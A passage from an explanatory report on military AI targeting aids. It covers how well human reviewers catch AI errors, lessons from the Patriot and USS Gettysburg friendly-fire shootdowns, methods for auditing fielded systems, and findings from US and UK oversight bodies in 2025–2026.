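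After withdrawing the aid, the unit can keep it running on live video with its marks hidden from the analysts and the targeting team, and compare those marks with vehicles that patrols identify. The reviewers would then get evidence from the conditions in which the aid failed, and nobody would use its marks to choose targets during the review.

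## Does human review catch the system's errors?

The earlier example assumed that an analyst catches 90% of the vehicle aid's false marks. If the analyst catches only 50%, 95 false marks get through review instead of 19. A rule that a person must review every mark can be followed at either catch rate, so somebody has to measure that rate, just as testers measure the model's error rate.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework in which the effectiveness of human oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. For the vehicle aid, the video must show enough to tell a farm truck from an army truck, the analyst must know the difference, and deleting a truck's mark must keep it off the target list.

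Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how often reviewers catch the system's errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks. People corrected the AI's errors less often with the kinds of assistance tested, even when their overall accuracy rose.

Suppose an AI system labels 90 of 100 vehicles correctly. An analyst working alone correctly labels 75 of those 90 and five of the ten the system got wrong, for a total of 80. When shown the system's labels, the analyst relies on them and correctly labels 88 of the 90 but only three of the ten, for a total of 91. Accuracy rises by 11 points, but the analyst now mislabels seven of the ten vehicles the system got wrong, up from five.

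### When the same image misleads both

It is tempting to multiply the two error rates. The aid wrongly marks 2% of civilian vehicles. If an analyst working alone mistakes 10% of civilian vehicles for military ones, the product is 0.2%, or 19 of the 9,500 civilian vehicles. But this is correct only if the aid and the analyst make their mistakes independently, and some vehicles are hard for both. Suppose a tenth of the civilian vehicles are dusty or half hidden:

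| Civilian vehicles | Number | Wrongly marked by the aid | Analyst's error rate working alone | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to identify | 8,550 | 19 | 5% | 1 |
| Hard to identify | 950 | 171 | 55% | 94 |
| All | 9,500 | 190 | 10% | 95 |

The overall error rates are still 2% and 10%, but 95 false marks survive instead of 19, because most of the aid's mistakes involve vehicles that the analyst also finds hard. The correct calculation uses the analyst's error rate on the vehicles that the aid got wrong:

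$$P(\text{both wrong}) = P(\text{aid wrong}) \times P(\text{analyst wrong} \mid \text{aid wrong}) = 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$$

The analyst in this example never defers to the machine. Automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, would make the result worse. A unit can tell the two problems apart by having analysts judge the same falsely marked vehicles with and without the marks. If the analysts are wrong about half the vehicles either way, they need a sharper camera or another sensor. If they are wrong about 10% without the marks and 50% with them, they should identify each vehicle before they see whether the aid marked it. The queue also has to include unmarked vehicles, or the analysts will know that the aid marked everything in it.

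*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) recommends measuring the correlation between human and AI errors and the chance that the two together detect a problem. It also argues that when AI only advises or audits, its errors remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention. That is plausible when the lapses come from fatigue, which doesn't affect software, but both the person and the AI can miss a truck hidden by dust.

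A second check is most useful when it draws on different evidence from the system's, such as a patrol's report. Officers described briefly checking that Lavender's targets were male, which could not reveal whether a man had been misidentified.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system with an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

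The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened. The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system, which should have replied automatically. It didn't, most likely because of a power failure that gave the Tornado's crew no warning. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

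The British inquiry found several contributing causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, though they could have been limited to the known threat from Iraq. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on identifying false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

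The crew's check was hardly independent. The computer had classified the track partly on the lack of an IFF reply, so when the crew also relied on it, they were counting the same evidence twice.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, writes in *Patriot Wars* that commanders by then wanted a "second look" before any launch, and that batteries left the Patriot in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. When electromagnetic interference caused the radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist, the officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires, and the missile's own seeker then found the jet.

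The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different, official account. Central Command concluded that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that the command centre ordered the launch. Each unit's report made the others more confident. In both accounts, extra people and steps failed to stop the error. Three operators who agree provide little more assurance than one if something has misled them all in the same way.

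The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. But the board found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence units shared too little information. It also found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

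Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements because real targets were so rare. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to match.

Hawley reports that the Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and as of 2017 crews were still making such mistakes in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

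### People can make the same mistake without automation

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected, and the other missed. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes a Navy investigation that put much of the blame on people. The captain had a poor grasp of the situation, and the team in the ship's command centre could not correct it. The strike group's watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

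Faulty equipment contributed to the shootdown. The data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and the ship's IFF had been unreliable for weeks, but the crew believed both were working. In its summary, quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the Navy also blames a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people willing to challenge a bad decision. Human review is a weak safeguard if the person deciding has the wrong information and nobody objects.

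### What experiments have measured

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject with a military task. It asked 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

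People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 19% for those least familiar with AI, rose to a peak of 29% as familiarity increased, then fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But a switch can correct a mistake as well as introduce one, so these percentages are not rates of automation bias. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they could barely tell the aircraft apart. They got only 53% of the practice rounds right with no time limit, when guessing would have given about 50%.

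In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of the cadets' answers followed it (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%), compared with 18.2% of the comparison group's (15.0–21.3%).

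Wrong advice about a choice between two answers can mislead only people who started with the right one. If both groups were as accurate in these rounds as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), the cadets gave up roughly a tenth of their right answers and the public about a third. The share of right answers given up is the more relevant figure for an analyst facing the aid's false marks.

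Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and treat this as a sign of aversion to algorithms. The figure probably includes many trials in which people were already right and had no reason to switch. Among the cadets, it includes 229 of the roughly 260 trials in which the advice was correct, and they probably started with a wrong answer in far fewer than 229.

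The cadets did better, but the study can't establish that their training was the reason. People weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point, the two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were already better at identifying aircraft. The experiment may also understate automation bias in the field, because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, while an analyst using the vehicle aid sees the mark first.

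Other studies disagree about how readily people defer. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people in simulations of decisions to kill reversed their identifications of enemies and civilians when a robot disagreed at random. Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, often questioned a robot's moral advice, and none of those it advised described following it blindly. People may defer to a machine more readily about what an object is than about what they ought to do. If so, they are more likely to accept the vehicle aid's errors, because it appears to report a fact.

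Evidence on current AI agents comes mainly from civilian work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A supervisor therefore can't tell from a reviewer's apparent effort or confidence whether the review caught the defects.

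### What helps reviewers find mistakes?

Reviewers need enough time to catch errors, but time alone is not sufficient. The harder rounds in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the effect of time alone is unclear. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that a pilot rushing to choose from a drone's rapid list of targets could overlook a wrongly tagged civilian aircraft. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure this effect.

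A minimum decision time would prevent instant approval, but it can't ensure that the analyst uses the time to check the system's output. The five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for autonomous weapons is less than the seven or ten seconds that participants had to check three features of one aircraft. A longer minimum would take up much more of analysts' time. At 30 seconds a mark, one analyst would need a little over five hours to review the vehicle aid's 640 marks, and 32 hours if the number of marks rose sixfold.

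Human review is also harder when there are many outputs to check and few are wrong, because people are poor at watching for something that almost never happens. Major General Michael Vane described the Patriot operator's job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a better model halves the number of false marks from 190 to 95, but the analyst's catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, 19 false marks still get past review, the same number as before.

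Confidence labels can raise trust without helping anyone find errors. When Horowitz and Kahn described the AI as extensively tested, people switched answers about 1.7 percentage points more often than when it was described as still in testing. The cadets were more sensitive to such labels, switching in 8.5% of trials with a well-tested adviser, human or AI, and 4.6% with one still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration. Relying on the labels would be sensible in an army that applied them honestly, but in their experiment the labels were unrelated to whether the advice was right.

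Explanations of a system's output have a mixed record of helping reviewers catch errors. Kahn and colleagues conclude from Romeo and Conti's (2025) research review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A caption such as "military: gun mount on roof" could help because the analyst can look for the gun mount, whereas a coloured patch over the truck gives the analyst nothing to check.

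The case for training is reasonable but incomplete. Hawley criticises the rote drills that Patriot crews practised before 2003 and recommends difficult cases that teach operators when to distrust the system. But neither the changes to Patriot training nor the comparison with West Point isolates the effect of a course. A force could measure that effect by randomly assigning half its analysts to practise on the aid's real mistakes, then comparing the share of new mistakes each group catches.

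### Testing reviewers with known errors

A unit can measure how often analysts catch errors during operations by adding known errors to their work. Airport security staff are tested in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. For the vehicle aid, engineers would collect clips of vehicles that the aid had wrongly marked and that a patrol had later identified as civilian. They would mix these clips into the day's queue, record whether the analysts rejected them, and remove every one before the list reached the targeting team.

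Twenty seeded errors are enough to detect a collapse in the catch rate. Analysts who still catch 90% of errors will miss six or more of the 20 only about 1% of the time, while analysts who catch 50% will miss that many about 98% of the time. Smaller changes take longer to detect. To tell a catch rate of 90% from one of 80%, with a 5% chance of a wrong conclusion each way, the unit needs about 135 seeded errors.

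The test takes up analysts' time. The three analysts in the earlier example can review 660 marks in a shift, enough for the aid's 640 and 20 seeded ones. At that pace the larger test takes seven shifts, or about three times as long if the unit wants a separate result for each analyst. Any further seeded marks would displace the aid's own marks, about 30% of which are false. If traffic doubles, the analysts have no spare capacity, although that is when the unit most needs to know whether they are keeping up.

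Seeding can also be dangerous. If the software fails to remove a seeded clip that an analyst has approved, the targeting team will receive a false target that the unit itself created. An analyst could also dismiss a real mark as a test. Both risks are reasons to run the first trials on a copy of the queue that is not connected to targeting.

The unit should seed correct marks as well, because an analyst who rejects everything will catch every false mark. If analysts wrongly reject 20% of the correct marks, the force misses 90 of the 450 military vehicles that the aid found. The test should also include unmarked military vehicles if analysts are supposed to notice what the aid missed. Kahn and colleagues could not measure such errors of omission, because everyone in their experiment had to identify every aircraft.

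### Should a person have to approve every attack?

Mandatory approval gives somebody the power to refuse and identifies who made the decision. Even a mediocre reviewer can prevent a lot of harm. An analyst who catches only half of the vehicle aid's false marks still removes 95 of them.

Human approval adds much less protection against errors when the approver has no time or no independent information. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The approver may still take the blame. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready status. Hawley considered a reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually said no disciplinary action was warranted.

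When a defence must act quickly, waiting for approval to fire can lead to deaths. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule in effect made the Patriot unusable against them. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested in an attack. Preventing both shootdowns would have saved three lives, but one missile landing on a crowded base could have killed many more.

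Human intervention can also introduce errors. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Fast defence works better when people exercise most of their judgement before the attack. Commanders can keep friendly aircraft in safe corridors, narrow the criteria for a hostile track and decide when to allow automatic mode. Criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have might have saved the Tornado without requiring the crew that shot it down to think faster.

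A strike on a truck can usually wait, so a force should require an analyst's approval for such strikes and give the analyst time and a second source of information. The risk assessment should use only the catch rate measured at the analyst's current workload. If nobody has measured it, the cautious assumption is that the analyst catches none of the 190 false marks.

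## How are military AI systems audited, and by whom?

A unit that measures its own error rates has a reason to measure them generously, because a bad result could cost it a system it wants to keep. In an audit, somebody who did not produce the results checks them. The check can be about process (did people follow the rules?) or about evidence (are the claims behind the approval true?). For the hypothetical vehicle aid, the two kinds of audit ask different questions about the same claims:

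| Approved claim | Process question | Evidence question |
|---|---|---|
| The unit uses version 3 | Did the right person approve each software change? | Does the fingerprint on every machine match version 3? |
| The false-positive rate is at most 2% | Did testers run the required tests and file the results? | How often does the aid wrongly mark vehicles known to be civilian? |
| Analysts check every mark | Did the analysts complete their training and sign off each mark? | How many false marks do they catch at their present workload? |
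| The unit uses the aid only in desert daylight | Did the commander issue an order to that effect? | Where and when did the drones fly with the marks switched on? |

A process audit is cheaper, and an auditor can do most of it from documents. It can give early warning, since a unit that skips training probably has weaker analysts. But a unit could satisfy every process check while its aid wrongly marked 5% of civilian vehicles. An evidence audit could reveal that error rate. The auditors would need secret footage, a working copy of the software and a way to find out what the vehicles were.

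### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a unit has used 20 copies of the aid for six months. They have examined 200,000 vehicles and marked 12,800 as military. A family then complains that a strike in March killed a farmer in his pickup, and an audit team arrives. The team can do its work only if the right records already exist:

| Step | What somebody must have logged |
|---|---|
| List the approved claims | The signed risk acceptance, its conditions and the test reports |
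| Confirm the fielded version | Fingerprints of the model and settings on each machine, with the date and author of every change |
| Trace the data | The origin, date, sensor and labeller of each image, and the data set it went into |
| Rerun the independent tests | The sealed footage, the right answers, the scoring program and the original result for each vehicle |
| Sample decisions | For each vehicle: image, time, place, score, mark, the analyst's verdict and the time spent on it |
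| Replay disputed cases | The original video, the exact settings and what the analyst's screen showed |
| Interview users | Duty rosters, training records and fault reports |
| Report and follow up | Each finding, who must fix it, the deadline and the evidence of the fix |

The team first turns the risk acceptance into claims that could prove false, such as "Version 3, with a threshold score of 0.60, wrongly marks at most 2% of civilian vehicles in desert daylight." This gives the team several things to check. "The aid is reliable" is too vague to test because no observation would contradict it.

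All 20 machines have the right fingerprint, but that shows only what is on them today. The record of changes shows that somebody lowered the threshold to 0.50 for nine days in March, when headquarters wanted more targets, and then put it back. Real inventories can also be wrong. In September 2025, the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven, warned the agency about unauthorised software on its networks. According to NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), by the end of March 2026 managers had investigated how the software got there, but a recommendation to remove it or assess it properly was still open.

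Next the team traces the test data. In the original independent test, the aid wrongly marked 12 of 1,000 civilian vehicles, so the testers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2%. The team finds that 400 of those vehicles also appear in the training footage, filmed a few minutes earlier. All 12 errors were among the other 600. Using only those 600, the testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3.2%. The aid may still meet its limit, but the test is no longer sufficient evidence of that.

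The team then runs version 3 again on the 600 clean vehicles, and it should get the same 12 wrong. If the 12 errors are on different vehicles, something has changed, perhaps the processor or the software's image compression, even though the total is the same. Repeating an old test shows whether the original report was accurate, but the team also needs new footage to learn whether the claim still holds in the unit's present district.

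The team draws 300 approved marks at random from the decision log. Every one has an analyst's signature, so the unit passes the process check. The team independently identifies 180 of the vehicles and finds that nine of them (5%) were civilian. It can't identify the other 120, so the share of mistakes among all 300 could be anywhere from 3%, if those were all military, to 43%, if they were all civilian. The report should give that range, because the unidentified vehicles may well be the ones that are hardest for the aid. The team also needs a second sample, of vehicles the aid did not mark, to check recall.

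Replaying the image of the farmer's pickup settles part of the family's complaint. Version 3 gives the pickup a score of 0.57, so it would not have been marked under the approved threshold of 0.60. The model scored the image as it always does, and the pickup was marked because the threshold had been changed. Since the log includes scores, the team can also list every other vehicle that scored between 0.50 and 0.60 in those nine days and find out whether the force attacked any of them. A replay is less conclusive for a score of 0.599, because different processors round numbers slightly differently and could put it on either side of the threshold.

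The team interviews the analysts without their supervisor and learns things that no log contains. The analysts explain that two of them share a login, so the records of individual review times are worthless for both. They also say they were told to trust all marks on one road. The log supports this, because the typical review there took under two seconds.

The team recommends that two people approve any change to the threshold. To follow up, it should return and try to change the setting with one login, because a memo announcing the new rule would be evidence of process only. American inspectors general use separate terms for a planned correction and a verified one. The Department of Defense OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s...* calls a recommendation "resolved" when managers have agreed to carry it out or have proposed a way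 to address it, and "closed" when the inspectors have verified the correction.

Logging all this takes relatively little storage. A video stream of five megabits per second fills 54 gigabytes a day, which adds up across a fleet, but small pictures of 10,000 vehicles, at 50 kilobytes each, take only half a gigabyte. Because those pictures leave out any vehicle the software failed to detect, the unit should also keep everything recorded around a strike and a random 1% of the full video, which adds about half a gigabyte a day.

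The unit must not be able to edit the log afterwards. One protection is for each entry to include a fingerprint of the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recalculate all the later ones, and a copy of the latest fingerprint held by another organisation will expose the change.

### What model cards and data cards prove

A model card is a short document in which developers state what a model is for, how they trained and tested it, and where it is likely to fail. A data card describes a data set's source, collection, labelling and known gaps. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on its responsible AI senior officers, suggests using model cards and supplier questionnaires in procurement.

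A dated model card or data card is good evidence of what a supplier claimed. If the model card for an aid that identifies vehicles lists only desert daylight as its operating conditions, and the unit flies it at dusk, the auditor has found a breach without running a test. If the data card shows that the footage included no buses, the auditor has reason to test the aid on buses first.

The card is much weaker evidence that the claims are true. The aid's developers could honestly report a false-positive rate of 1.2% on 1,000 "independent" vehicles if they never noticed that some of those vehicles were also in the training footage. The card also can't show which version is on the unit's machines or what threshold the analysts are using. It is more useful if it includes the model's fingerprint and the result for each test vehicle, because an auditor can then repeat the test.

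### Attacks by friends and inquiries after accidents

Red-teaming in service means that a friendly team tries to defeat a system as a unit actually uses it, including the unit's staff and procedures. The team might drive a truck with painted panels past the drone, or send the system administrator a forged request to lower the threshold. The team should log the time of each action so that nobody mistakes the exercise for a real attack and every planted target is removed from the target list. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out weaknesses that other teams or methods might find.

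A new team can find many problems even after the mandatory reviews are complete. An American team found 50 more safety-critical issues in an uncrewed aircraft after those reviews but before the flight test, when faults are still fairly cheap to fix. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, argued in the *Director's Introduction* to its annual report in early 2025 that software and AI are too complex to test adequately in dedicated operational tests alone. It wanted to also use data from training, large exercises and even operations.

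Incident investigation works backwards from harm. Its advantage is that investigators can follow one case through the software, equipment, training and orders. The Navy's inquiry into the USS Gettysburg shootdown uncovered equipment faults that the crew did not know about. One of them, unreliable identification equipment, had lasted for weeks, so an audit could have found it beforehand from maintenance records and a few interviews. The British inquiry into the 2003 Tornado shootdown examined the Patriot's worldwide criteria for hostile missiles, a setting that matched the wrong threat.

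An investigation can't give an error rate, because it starts with cases that somebody already knows went wrong. It also has to start before the records are erased. If the vehicle aid overwrites its video after 30 days and the farmer's family reaches an investigator after 45, the investigator can't replay it. A sensible rule would preserve the video, settings and software version after every strike until somebody has established what the strike hit.

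### Access, independence and the power to stop

The main auditors of military AI in the United States and Britain have different strengths:

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | Test plans and data for programmes on its oversight list | Set up by law; reports to the defence secretary and Congress | None in the field, though its findings inform production decisions |
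| Inspectors general | A legal right to see people and materials | Inside the department, but under their own law | None; they make recommendations |
| GAO | Documents, interviews and surveys | Works for Congress | None; it makes recommendations |
| Congress | Reports and briefings, some of them secret | A separate branch of government | Can refuse money or ban a use by law, but slowly |
| British responsible AI senior officers | Their own organisation's records and experts | Senior leaders of the organisation they assess | The organisation must withdraw a system that goes outside acceptable bounds |

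None of these auditors has deep access, real independence and the power to switch a system off immediately. That power belongs to the commander and the officers above, who also want the targets it identifies. For a targeting aid, the best arrangement would probably be an agreed rule that its use stops automatically when an outside auditor finds a problem, such as an unapproved version. It would stay suspended until a named official signed to turn it back on, which the official could do in an emergency.

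The Pentagon's inspector general has broad access on paper. Its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) cites a 1978 law that authorises access to whatever personnel and materials its inspectors judge necessary. The follow-up began in June 2026 and is meant to establish the status of open recommendations from five earlier reports, including one on Maven and one on how the Pentagon governs and buys AI. This check is useful because nobody else may notice if an agreed fix was never made.

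### What auditors found in 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent audit is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. It examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

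GAO surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. But three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified any operational risks, so they had none for a senior official to accept. Four reported that none of the system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. GAO warned that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are. Officials were also describing their own systems, which could be better or worse than their answers suggest.

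In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished. About 55% were complete, compared with a target of 76% for the end of fiscal year 2025 (Bureaucracy Times, *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets*, 2026). GAO also found that the Pentagon's chief AI office had counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether Responsible AI was being put into practice, so finishing all 64 would not have shown that any system had become safer.

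The Pentagon division responsible for this work had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during that gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, and both remain open.

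The standard changed during the audit. GAO notes that the January 2026 AI strategy described Responsible AI as using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. A programme could comply with that description without making progress on the 2022 plan, so an auditor has to state which version of the rules a finding refers to.

The inspectors general examined Maven more closely but published less about it. The Department of Defense OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024) is dated 9 September 2024, and the joint report with the geospatial agency's inspector general came out 17 months later, on 10 February 2026. In the unclassified summary, the inspectors credit the agency with significant progress in integrating Maven and fielding it in line with policy, but criticise it for having no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's capabilities. The summary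 contains no recall, precision or false-positive rate, so the public part is an audit of process. Any version of Maven that the inspectors examined early on may have been out of date by the time they reported.

On the wider question of civilian harm, the Department of War OIG (2026) lists a May evaluation of how effectively the Pentagon had carried out its plan for reducing such harm and whether it had met the plan's deadlines. Meeting those deadlines would not by itself show whether fewer civilians died.

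The Pentagon is often slow to act on GAO's recommendations, which GAO can keep on a public list for years but can't enforce. GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing in December 2025. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It had not addressed any of them by 12 August 2026, according to a letter from members of Congress. GAO also has an open recommendation that the Pentagon set a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce, and had received no new information on it by September 2025.

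### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good weapons. He said the office would keep its legally required duties and the department would save more than $300 million a year.

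Published figures for the office's earlier size differ because some count posts and others people:

| Date | Civilian staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 126 authorised posts, 106 of them filled | Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) |
| Before the order | 82 people, plus 12 military staff | A defence official, in DefenseScoop |
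| June 2025 | 30 authorised posts | GAO |
| January 2026 | 45 authorised posts | GAO |

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell too, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some left for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests, cancellations and mergers. Even so, the load went from about two programmes per authorised civilian post to nearly six in June 2025, and was still almost four after the partial recovery. (These posts include administrative staff, so each specialist had more.)

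GAO credited the changes with streamlining some processes but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order also led to the closure of the directorate that handled emerging technologies. DOT&E had issued its first manual on testing AI less than six months before the order.

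Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. Legislators attacked the decision to cut it. Senator Elizabeth Warren predicted in June 2025 that the cut "will cost service members' lives" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). In the August 2026 letter, members of both armed services committees complained that the Pentagon had still not provided an analysis to justify the cut, and asked whether it had relied on any study for the $300 million figure (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

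GAO's evidence supports a more modest criticism than Warren's prediction. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not confirm a case. The lack of a confirmed case is only slightly reassuring, since a smaller test office will also document fewer faults. The Pentagon's best argument is that late weapons also lead to deaths. Hegseth made this argument in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument holds for delays caused by paperwork but not for faults that a tester would have found, because those faults go into operations along with the weapon.

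The gap is widest among programmes on a faster buying route, the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 of them. Its staff told GAO they feared that the services might use the route to avoid tests the law requires. If the vehicle aid were bought this way, the independent test set and the trusted agent might exist only if the people running the programme chose to have them. GAO raised the option of Congress closing this gap by adding these programmes to the office's legal mandate. Congress has already required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office's duties, though the letter's signatories believe that the department isn't complying.

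### British annual statements

In Britain, the responsible AI senior officer in each defence organisation submits a yearly statement on how the organisation governs AI, backed by evidence that others could audit. The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of these statements in October 2025. Seventeen organisations had appointed an officer, including the Army, the Royal Air Force and the Hydrographic Office.

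The ministry admits that its work on responsible AI is at an early stage. In every statement, the most significant challenge was a shortage of qualified people. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority did not yet use AI. Some organisations found it hard to assure systems because contract terms were inconsistent and suppliers varied in ability.

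The exercise is a weak audit. The officers do not act as "developers, testers, or certifiers", so they vouch that governance arrangements exist and rely on others for the technical evidence. The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but it published no error rates, incident counts or other figures that a reader could use to test this. It also did not report whether anyone had withdrawn a system. The summary ends by calling for action on its recommendations, but the published text does not list them.

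A better statement for an organisation that uses the vehicle aid would fit on one page. It could give the number of approved systems, the number running an approved version on the day of a surprise check, the date each catch rate was last measured, and the number of suspensions. An enemy would learn little from these figures. The Defence Safety Authority or another body outside the organisation could check a few of them each year.

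### Secrecy, contracts and missing logs

Some secrecy is necessary. If auditors published that the aid often misses trucks under netting, the enemy would hide its trucks under netting. But secrecy also hides results that wouldn't help anyone attack the system. The full Maven report is secret. On its page for the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, the Department of War OIG withholds even the text of the report's one recommendation, although the agency's own inspector general has published the gist. The same inspectors started an alert about the agency's "Support to the Targeting Enterprise" in March 2026. Its objective is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it concerns AI.

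Unclassified material can also become harder to find. According to the legislators' letter, the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website by 31 July 2026. POGO, a watchdog group, has put copies online, but public access to government reports should not depend on a charity.

Contracts also limit which data auditors can see. To trace the vehicle aid's training data, an auditor needs the right to access it, but the supplier may own the data or have bought it from someone who forbids sharing. The force has to secure that right before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier. GAO found that the Pentagon and three other agencies did not require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which terms on data rights and testing had worked. New contract teams may therefore repeat earlier mistakes.

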